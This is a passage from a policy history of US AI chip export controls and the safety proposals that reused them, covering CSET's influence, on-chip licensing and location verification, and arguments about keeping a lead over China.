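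Officials also had to stop companies from getting below 4,800 by selling the same technology in smaller pieces. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, and a buyer could use twice as many. The Bureau added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. Half an A100 would have the same density. Under the revision, a chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence once its TPP reached 1,600, which caught the half-sized chip. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed under the new limits.

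Officials disagreed over the revision. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House refused. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did favour another change, which extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. She later described trying to hold China back as "a fool's errand".

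### Identical clusters in Virginia and Shenzhen

A cluster of 10,000 A100s running for ninety days at 40 per cent of its peak speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, whether it was in Virginia or Shenzhen. If operators in both places used the same software and the same plan to train a general-purpose model that might turn out to be beyond their control, the two models would be equally dangerous.

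The exporter would need a licence to ship the chips to Shenzhen, and officials would presume they should refuse it, but the operator in Virginia would need no licence and would not have to test the model or tell anyone about it. Biden's executive order of the following year would not have changed this, because it required developers to notify the government only of training runs starting at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as in this example.

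The presumption of refusal would still apply if the Shenzhen cluster belonged to a hospital that wanted to read cancer scans, or to an American company with an excellent safety record, because under the 2022 rule the Bureau looked at where the chips were going. After 2023, it also looked at where the buyer had its headquarters. The Bureau's one provision about whole machines, a control on parts for supercomputers, covers only supercomputers in China or on their way there.

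A safety advocate could still welcome the absence of the Shenzhen cluster, because it meant one reckless developer instead of two. But the rule gave the government no way to find out what the developer in Virginia was doing, and a Chinese company could still rent the Virginia cluster over the internet. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau when it issued both rules, described remote access as a riskier problem than smuggling in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

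### From CSET to the White House

Several writers have credited or blamed AI safety advocates for the rule, even though it ignores what developers do with their chips. Jacob Davis made the case most bluntly in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), he argued that longtermists had been "key players" in Biden's decision. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today, and many of them regard AI as the greatest danger to that future. A year later, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, Davis wrote that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET.

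Davis relied mainly on careers. Four former CSET people held relevant posts while the administration prepared the rule.

| Person | Before | Post in the Biden administration | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Researcher on existential risk at Oxford; first director of CSET | Senior White House posts in technology and national security, 2021–22 | Existential risk; a democratic lead in chips |
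| Tarun Chhabra | Brookings; CSET | Senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council | Military and strategic advantage over China |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; senior fellow at CSET | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council; later White House adviser on AI | American leadership, with safety as a help to progress |
| Saif Khan | Author of CSET's main chip papers | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council, from April 2021 | A democratic lead in chips; in one 2021 paper, unsafe AI development |

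Davis also pointed to the papers and testimony in which Khan and Matheny had argued for equipment controls. He thought the Bureau's warnings about supercomputers and weapons design could have come from a CSET paper.

The Wire China later supplied better evidence from interviews with people who had been involved. Biden's incoming team was told during the transition to start work on equipment controls. By 2021 the four CSET alumni were in government, together with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI. Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, backed them as they turned their ideas into a plan to restrict equipment and then extended it to AI chips and foreign-made goods. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the departments to agree. A former Commerce official recalled that his team used existing law and "stretched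 the rubber band as far as it could go". Allen judged CSET and the Commission to be the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

Matheny left to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in July 2022, three months before the controls were published. His departure does not rule out a role in shaping them, since Biden had approved the controls by early that year.

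But the final policy differed from CSET's papers in two ways. Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling it chips for peaceful use, while the administration denied it both. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the complete halt to AI chip sales was among the biggest surprises. Khan and Flynn had also proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands act together. The United States went first, while the Japanese and Dutch governments were still reluctant, and they didn't agree to follow until January 2023.

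The Bureau justified its distrust of civilian buyers by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. American officials said this made it hard to tell who would end up using a product. Chhabra made a similar argument in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview. In his view, Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public life. If so, Khan's distinction between peaceful and military customers could not hold. The CSET alumni may well have changed their minds once in office, but someone reading only their old papers would not have predicted the rule.

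### What the officials thought the controls were for

In the same interview, Chhabra said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that the argument people understood most easily was that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design. He added that this was true, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer guessed that such work used perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the chips.

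So at least one architect of the policy thought the weapons-design argument, prominent in the published rule, was the easy one to explain but not the most important. This is consistent with Buchanan's recollection in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the chip controls were related to AI and came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The officials were acting on a forecast that larger models trained on more chips would become very powerful, when few people in Washington had used a large model.

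AI safety advocates had been making that forecast for years, and it may be their community's main contribution to the policy. But the forecast also supports the national-security rationale, and Chhabra used it that way. He told ChinaTalk that China was actively planning military operations against the United States, and that if AI capabilities might be transformative, Washington should accept more collateral damage to deny them to China. By the time of the interview he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which AI safety advocates had founded, but he took that job after leaving government, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in 2022.

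Buchanan said that AI could progress faster if it progressed more safely. He gave the example of railways, where safety standards reduced accidents and let trains run faster. In the same conversation, he spoke of making sure that the Chinese did not build the technology on their own. On this view, safety helps the United States win and is no reason for it to slow down.

### The case for an ordinary security policy

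American officials were restricting Chinese weapons laboratories' access to computing before CSET existed. The 2022 rule singled out 28 Chinese organisations for tighter treatment. Four of them had been on the Entity List, the government's blacklist, since February 2015 because officials believed their supercomputers were involved in work on nuclear explosives. Officials added others in 2019 and 2021 for their ties to the Chinese military.

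The first Trump administration then developed the methods. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. The results were disappointing because suppliers argued that goods that hadn't been shipped from America were not American exports. So in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government over ASML's most advanced machines. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had found the choke-point and the Trump administration had shown that the legal tools worked. Chhabra credited Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, with starting the effort. Estevez called the whole sequence a "continuity of action" from Trump to Biden.

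Estevez had spent his career in defence procurement, and he explained the controls in those terms. He said that American forces should never enter a fair fight, that the future of military operations lay in AI, and that withholding the best chips was much like having the better radar. When his office considered a major control, officials asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control would work, whether they could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether they needed allies, and how the adversary might retaliate. He said the aim in this case was to slow the development of AI for military use in China, a rationale that did not depend on fear of AI itself.

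More senior officials stated more general aims. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered on 16 September, Sullivan (2022) placed AI, microelectronics and quantum information among the technologies that would matter most over the coming decade. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The National Security Commission on AI had asked for a two-generation lead the year before. According to four people who knew of his instructions, Biden wanted the chip controls kept narrow but told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition generally.

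Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China held military exercises and fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the controls more urgent and created an "enabling environment", though the controls were not a response to them. In August the administration also privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

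Any president's advisers might have put these pieces together. But Sullivan's doctrine cannot explain the policy entirely independently of the CSET alumni, because Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan worked for the council he led and may have helped form the doctrine.

### What shared careers can prove

Officials who had worked at CSET had colleagues who had studied the subject and could discuss it with them. Khan had also favoured equipment controls in his papers before he had any power to introduce them. Neither fact shows why the administration appointed him. Sullivan may have adopted a policy that CSET's alumni brought him, or he may have hired them because they had already worked out the details of a policy he wanted. The instruction to begin work during the transition suggests that somebody senior was interested early, but by then CSET had been publishing on the subject for more than a year.

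Careers are even weaker evidence of motives. CSET had recruited from the CIA and the Pentagon as well as from effective altruism. Of the four officials, Matheny has by far the clearest record of concern about existential risk. Listing all four as longtermists, as Davis did with several people who had been at the centre, assumes what needs to be proved. Davis included Kevin Wolf, who joined CSET in February 2022 after a long career in export control, in which he had held the top job in the Obama administration. That career can explain his enthusiasm for the controls without longtermism.

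Davis's argument from vocabulary has a similar weakness. If the Bureau's language about missiles and surveillance resembles CSET's, that is partly because CSET deliberately wrote for readers in the security agencies. The Bureau's statement of its purposes contains none of the language about accidents and uncontrolled systems that would distinguish a safety advocate from a Pentagon planner.

Readers in the effective altruism community who replied to the 2023 article mostly did not dispute its claim about CSET. One of them, who disputed much of the rest, agreed that CSET had been a major contributor and thought that whether this was good or bad depended on one's view of the risk from AI. Davis had said that the controls damaged global supply chains and had failed to hold back Chinese research. The respondent answered that China had around a tenth of the chip market or less, that most chip factories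 had spare capacity because demand was weak, and that falling profits at memory-chip makers reflected the business cycle. The respondent also said that the gap between what Nvidia could sell in China, such as the A800, and its best products would widen with time. Others argued at length over whether Eric Schmidt, the Commission's chairman, was a longtermist. One participant considered the label irrelevant, because if influential people did harm in the name of AI risk, the movement that had spread the idea should think worse of its own record.

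Officials' testimony supports much of what Davis claimed. People from CSET did much to shape what the controls covered and how they worked, and without them the rule might have come later or had more loopholes. But there is very little evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI led the government to adopt the controls. That evidence consists of Matheny's earlier interests, one box in a paper by Khan, and the source of CSET's funding. By contrast, the people who approved the policy gave a series of documented military and strategic reasons for it.

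### How effective altruists reacted

Members of the movement outside Washington do not seem to have known of any campaign by the movement for chip controls. Within about a week of the announcement, one of them posted a summary for the others and expressed surprise at how strong the policy was and how little anyone had discussed its bearing on global catastrophic risks. The member asked how far the controls would delay Chinese AI and whether they would eventually produce a powerful, self-sufficient Chinese industry, but did not say whether the policy was good or bad.

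The author also asked whether the controls would affect the risk of war. Countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting, so cutting China off might make conflict more likely. But some scholars think the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes an established one, and the controls might postpone that moment. If the controls did raise the risk of war, they could increase existential risk overall even if slowing Chinese AI reduced it. Finally, the author asked whether a dispute over chips might harm cooperation on climate change, pandemics and the use of space.

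In the replies, one reader admired the competence of whoever had designed the rules. Another, who had taught students at a Chinese university, thought the rules would convince Beijing that it was in an AI arms race and should spend more. When a third wrote that China did not care about existential risk from AI, a fourth asked for evidence that the US government cared more. The answer was that OpenAI and DeepMind took the danger seriously, and that the people worried about AI, who mostly spoke English, could reach American policymakers more easily than Chinese ones. Someone else then pointed to principles the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published in 2019, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

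One commenter thought it very unlikely that the idea of transformative AI, as effective altruists understood it, had even partly influenced officials, since every large company said AI was the future and few meant much by it. Chhabra's later account suggests this was too dismissive, at least about the people who drafted the policy. Another reader, who expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years, warned that once China made its own chips, the United States could no longer use chip supply as leverage for common safety standards, a drawback that a purely national-security analysis could easily miss.

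## 2023–2024: Safety proposals built on export-control rules

The October 2022 rule gave the US government a legal definition of a powerful AI chip and an agency to enforce it, both of which domestic AI safety policy lacked. Over the next two years, people who wanted to govern every developer of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), including American ones, wrote proposals that reused the definition and the agency.

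### A safety list with an export threshold

By 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, was the foundation's senior programme officer for AI governance. He also sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay. That April, his *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023) listed measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI. He wrote that the opinions were his own and not the foundation's, that none of the ideas was original to him, and that none had received enough scrutiny.

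Most of the list concerned developers. He wanted them to obtain licences for frontier models, submit to independent safety tests and report accidents. But he thought such rules could fail if someone trained a model on chips the government didn't know about. He therefore proposed that officials track advanced chips and require a licence from anyone who brought together enough of them to train a frontier model. He suggested using the threshold in the October 2022 export controls to decide which chips to track.

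The export rule would not have applied to a cluster of 10,000 A100s in Virginia. Muehlhauser's proposal would have put those chips on a register and required their operator to get a licence if officials set the limit below 10,000 chips. It would have regulated chips in the United States using a threshold that the Commerce Department had chosen to hold back China.

He also wanted security features on the chips. Officials could use these to check compliance with export controls and domestic rules, to limit how many chips an owner linked together, or to shut chips down in an emergency. He suggested that large clusters have a power switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked such a switch.

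Some of the post's vocabulary also came from export control. The first item on its list was "software export controls", which would restrict the export of frontier models to anyone. Export rules usually treat friendly and hostile countries differently, but this one would have treated them the same, and the post never mentioned China.

Muehlhauser explained in a footnote why he left the existing chip controls off the list. He saw arguments on both sides, but thought the controls on chipmaking machines helped "preserve a unified supply chain" to which governments could later apply safety rules. Chinese-made chips would escape such rules, so on this reasoning the controls against China were useful because they kept worldwide safety rules possible.

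In the same footnote, Muehlhauser weakly opposed American subsidies for chip factories and AI research because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. This suggests that his aim was not simply to stay ahead of China. Most people with only that aim would have wanted controls and subsidies together, as the National Security Commission on AI had.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Muehlhauser's list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). One critic thought the hardware proposal would put all computing under surveillance and drive much of it underground, and wondered whether he could still bring a computer home from Mexico. Muehlhauser's proposal covered only the most advanced chips, not ordinary laptops, but he gave no detail on who would see the data the chips reported.

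### Chips that need permission to run

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published a fuller design by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in January 2024. CNAS (2024) announced it as a collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Aarne worked. IAPS was a new group concerned with the risks of frontier AI.

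CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) begins with the faults of export controls. The controls have to cover whole countries to work, which costs American companies sales and encourages foreign customers to design products without American parts. Smugglers get around them anyway. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that if chips could enforce conditions themselves, officials could restrict particular users and uses instead of whole countries.

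The proposals described two main mechanisms. With verification, a chip's owner proves a claim about a job, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over the data. A sealed-off part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, confirms the claim. With an operating licence, a security module on the chip checks for a valid key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the regulator learns that someone smuggled the chip, it declines to renew the key and the chip stops working.

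Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses something similar to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But these products are rarely designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The proposal was to start with software updates on exported chips, then make tampering leave traces that inspectors could find, and finally make tampering impractical. It estimated that leading companies would need between eighteen months and four years.

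Under the plan, the Commerce Department would use export controls to reward companies that built in the features. It would promise them access to foreign markets, which might include a weaker presumption against licensing sales to lower-risk customers in China. An interagency group would work to get the mechanisms into every data-centre chip of a type subject to export controls, so chips installed in the United States, in Virginia for example, could have them too.

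The report's language also covered both cases. It followed the custom in computer security and used "adversary" for anyone who tried to defeat a mechanism, and a footnote explained that this could simply be a company evading regulations. A Pentagon reader would naturally have thought of China. When IAPS later reused the report's categories of attacker, it gave US technology companies as an example of the mildest kind.

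The report called export enforcement an especially promising near-term use of on-chip features. Later uses included international agreements and rules on large training runs, such as the reports that Biden's executive order required of American developers. Once the features were on the chips, the report added, governments "need not" use them immediately. This was a large part of the appeal for safety advocates, since hardware takes years to spread and a mandate against smuggling would put the features in place early. But future officials would decide how to use them, and might never use them for safety. The report's summary warned of irresponsible people using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but did not mention AI escaping human control.

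The April 2024 technical paper *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* combined the two rationales more visibly. It describes offline licensing, a version of the operating licence that some existing chips could support within a year. The title refers to export controls, but the abstract begins by recommending the mechanism as a way to prevent "unregulated training of potentially dangerous frontier AI models".

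In December, CNAS (2024) returned to the privacy objection and contrasted Apple's security module, which protects the owner, with the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door for officials. Both are security hardware, so a government that promises to require "secure chips" could mean either kind.

### How a chip can show where it is

An export licence names a destination, but officials have no reliable way to check that a chip stays there. GPS doesn't solve this problem, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an attacker can fake them. Researchers once faked such signals with about $200 of equipment.

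Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024) proposed timing the chip's replies instead.

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key on each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
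4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip cannot have answered early.
5. The server halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose the landmark is in Osaka and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds.

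- Time each way: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds
- Greatest distance: 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the chip isn't there. It could be in Tokyo or Seoul, or in the same building as the server on a slow connection. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the distance, because cables bend, networks get congested and the chip takes time to sign. In an example that Brass and Aarne took from real network data, a signal took 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between Tokyo and Osaka. That gives a limit of 933 kilometres, although the cities are only about 400 kilometres apart.

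The one-way figure for Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. A circle that large includes much of China but also many places where the chip would be legal. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but investigators can treat a slow one only as a reason to look. If the chip must answer within a fixed time, a smuggler gains little by adding delay.

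The smuggler has to make the signal faster. A private fibre line avoids congestion, but a round trip from Shanghai to Osaka would still take at least 13.6 milliseconds, which is too long for a 10-millisecond limit, though perhaps not for a looser one. Radio and laser links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres a millisecond. At that speed, a chip could be 1,500 kilometres away and still answer within 10 milliseconds, which puts Shanghai back inside the circle. Officials could use the higher speed in their calculations, since no signal can travel faster, but Brass and Aarne expected that many chips that were where their owners said would then fail the test, perhaps more than half.

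An attacker could also take over a landmark and report false times. The method depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could put it in a device next to the server and have the device respond in place of a chip in Shanghai.

Even a perfect result would not show who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Tokyo would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet, or an American laboratory there were using it to train something dangerous. The test also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that it would miss a theft during shipping until somebody plugged the chip in.

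The costs are small for the industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. By 2026 engineers had built a rough prototype for the H100, Nvidia was developing its own version, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have required some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

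### What each mechanism is for

Each mechanism could serve both rationales, though seldom equally well.

| Mechanism | What it does | Safety purpose | China purpose | What its authors put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Records who holds advanced chips | Shows who could train a dangerous model | Reveals chips that have disappeared | Muehlhauser: safety |
| Cluster licence | Requires permission to gather many chips | Lets officials set conditions for every large developer | Exposes clusters that front companies build for Chinese users | Muehlhauser: safety |
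| Emergency power switch | Shuts down a cluster | Stops a system that is doing harm | Very little | Muehlhauser: safety |
| Verification of jobs | Lets an owner prove how a chip was used | Checks training rules or a treaty | Checks that a foreign buyer keeps to a licence | CNAS: export enforcement |
| Operating licence | Disables a chip that lacks a current key | Stops unregulated training | Makes smuggled chips useless | CNAS: export enforcement |
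| Location verification | Limits how far a chip can be from a server | Helps to find undeclared clusters | Shows that a chip is outside China | IAPS: export enforcement |

Of these, location verification has the largest gap in difficulty between its two uses. To catch smuggling, officials need only establish that a chip is outside a few restricted countries, and IAPS thought companies should probably add that ability as soon as possible. Finding an undeclared cluster would require locating chips to within several kilometres, which is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of methods for policing a treaty, likewise rates the technique as feasible but imprecise. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore have recommended using it first to enforce export controls on China, because that use would work.

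### Fellowships, grants and think tanks

These proposals reached Washington through a small group of institutions with overlapping funders. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that IAPS was funded by Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. A person familiar with the matter told her that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, another recipient of Open Philanthropy grants. She also found that some of the new groups wanted tighter restrictions on chip exports to China and limits on advanced models.

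By late 2023, more than a dozen fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. One of Horizon's founders, Remco Zwetsloot, had come from CSET.

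RAND, which Jason Matheny had run since leaving the White House, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on advanced AI, and $10 million in May for research on biological threats. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. CSET still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its money.

Politico drew these connections together in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its main charge, that the network was distracting Congress from harms AI was already causing, came from critics and had little to do with China. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, gave bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as examples of these harms. She also feared that licences for advanced AI would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of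 Brown University called the worry about catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

Other critics objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not work on laws in which their funder had an interest, because doing so was a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

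The organisations disputed most of this. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no particular policy, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows and denied that anyone involved was after money. He said licences would burden rich companies most, because only they built models that would need licences. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. Senators' offices said the senators made the decisions.

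Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that slightly weakens Horizon's claim about selection. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The first statement shows that the founders hoped to attract people with such concerns, but not that they turned others away.

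The connection to chip controls became clearer two years later. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's own profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security as a way to reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. The newspaper also reported that Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, almost certainly Biden's executive order on AI. As RAND's head, Matheny had reason to emphasise its influence, and "informed" could mean very little, but he was claiming a part in both a rule against China and a rule for American developers within the same month.

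### Did anyone choose the framing on purpose?

In 2023, the network that Politico described spoke openly about AI risks that did not depend on China, which is some evidence against the idea that safety advocates had settled on China as a cover story. That spring, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent a licensing proposal to about forty congressional staff members, by his own account. He wanted to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, an arms-control phrase, but he meant American models too. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had underscored the fright in his soul. Alstott asked some recipients of his proposal to keep it and his name off the public internet, which RAND explained by saying the document was unfinished, but the draft itself was open about what he wanted.

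Better evidence comes from people who described similar technology to different readers. In January 2024, Aarne and his co-authors at CNAS presented governable chips as a way to manage risks to US national security, with export enforcement as the near-term use. In August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) introduced closely related hardware as a means of international governance. Two of the co-authors worked at a British government research agency, which also commissioned a sequel, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In it, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discussed safety norms to prevent loss of control and an international body to oversee chip production. They also considered having rival blocs each build part of the security hardware, so that neither had to trust the other. These aims are very different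 from keeping China behind, although the two designs are not identical and an author's views can develop in a year.

The case for location verification also varies clearly with the audience. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, justifies it as a way to limit AI misuse and malfunctions, which would be needed even if researchers learn to align AI with human aims. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, defends the same technique as a way to stop chips from reaching "foreign adversaries". The fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement that compared AI to other risks of extinction.

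These documents show that advocates chose what to emphasise for each audience, but not that they deceived anyone. None contains advice to talk about China in order to win support for safety rules. CNAS published its long-term aims in the same summary as its case for export enforcement, and Muehlhauser put his reasoning in a public footnote. Avellar and Grunewald also write openly that export controls offer a chance to test tools that could later support international agreements on AI, while being useful to the United States in the meantime.

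There are also innocent explanations for the order of the aims. CNAS writes for people who work on national security. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on chip-based mechanisms in its October 2023 export rule, so anyone who replied was bound to discuss exports. There was no international AI agreement for the chips to enforce, but smugglers were already evading export controls. Somebody may plausibly have weighed these considerations and decided to lead with China because they expected the safety argument to fail, but for 2023 and 2024 that remains an inference from titles, funding and the order of paragraphs.

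## 2024: The argument for a democratic lead, and the reply that it endangers everyone

In 2024, two writers who had worked on AI safety argued openly that staying ahead of China was part of making AI safe, because only a country well ahead of its rivals could be careful without falling behind. If they were right, advocates did not need to hide a safety rationale behind a national-security one, or the reverse.

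Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about what AI could do for health and poverty but has a section on war and government. He wrote about chips again in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost.

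Both men had money at stake. Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories to sell AI models, so denying them chips weakens its competitors. In the January essay he declined to discuss whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his, and wrote that the controls were not "a way to duck the competition". Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to teaching notes from Aalborg University, he then founded an AI investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, which came to manage more than $1.5 billion. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of his series, he mentions a leveraged bet on Nvidia in early 2023. Such a fund gains if investors expect spending on AI to rise sharply, as he predicted it would. It is less clear that the fund gains from chip controls, since Nvidia loses customers when sales to China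 are banned.

### The argument from lead time

At its strongest, the case for joining safety to competition goes like this.

1. AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it could gain a military and economic dominance that nobody else can reverse.
3. Making such AI safe will take time, and only a country with a large lead has time to spare.
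4. Advanced chips are the input that a rival would find hardest to replace, so withholding them is the surest way to keep the lead.
5. The United States and its allies should therefore withhold chips from China, for the sake of safety as well as their own security.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei each make only part of the argument that chip controls would protect a lead and so allow time for safety. Aschenbrenner argues at length that a lead would allow that time, but he doubts that a chip shortage will hold China back. Amodei argues at length for withholding chips, but he never says in his January essay that the leader would use its lead to slow down.

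### How soon, and how decisive

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, before the end of the decade. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) still described AI of this kind as possibly close, and expected it by 2028.

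An official can think the possibility worth preparing for without accepting any of these dates. But whether chip controls are wise depends partly on the date, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If powerful AI arrives in two years, that industry will come too late to matter much, but if AI takes fifteen years, the United States may by then have lost its hold over China's chip supply.

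The claim about dominance is that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower every rival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner reasoned that a country with superintelligence could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. He compared this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, a technological lead he put at twenty to thirty years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, was defeated and lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large a military advantage.

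He also argued that nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors might find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles on the ground, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. If AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of a few months could be enough.

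The Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can do once an army has the equipment and knows how to use it. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a country could turn research into working weapons, which have to be tested, manufactured and deployed. Aschenbrenner acknowledged these obstacles but thought the leader would overcome them within years. Amodei was more guarded, writing only that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help make better AI systems. He also worried that if China only matched its rivals in AI, it could pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent, money and industry to military uses.

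### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner gave the example of a leading country that needs six more months, partway through an intelligence explosion, to be confident of controlling its systems. With a two-year lead, it could take that time and still be eighteen months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind unless its rival also stopped. He suggested that the leader might instead divert much of its compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thought each side in a close race would be too afraid of the other to pause or divert compute.

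This argument gives safety advocates a reason to support measures that hurt only China, even if they regard an American accident as just as dangerous as a Chinese one. But it depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Aschenbrenner considered the dangers real but "manageable". If solving alignment took five years, a two-year lead would run out three years too early, and the leader would have to choose between stopping anyway and building a system it could not control.

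### Whether chips would keep the lead

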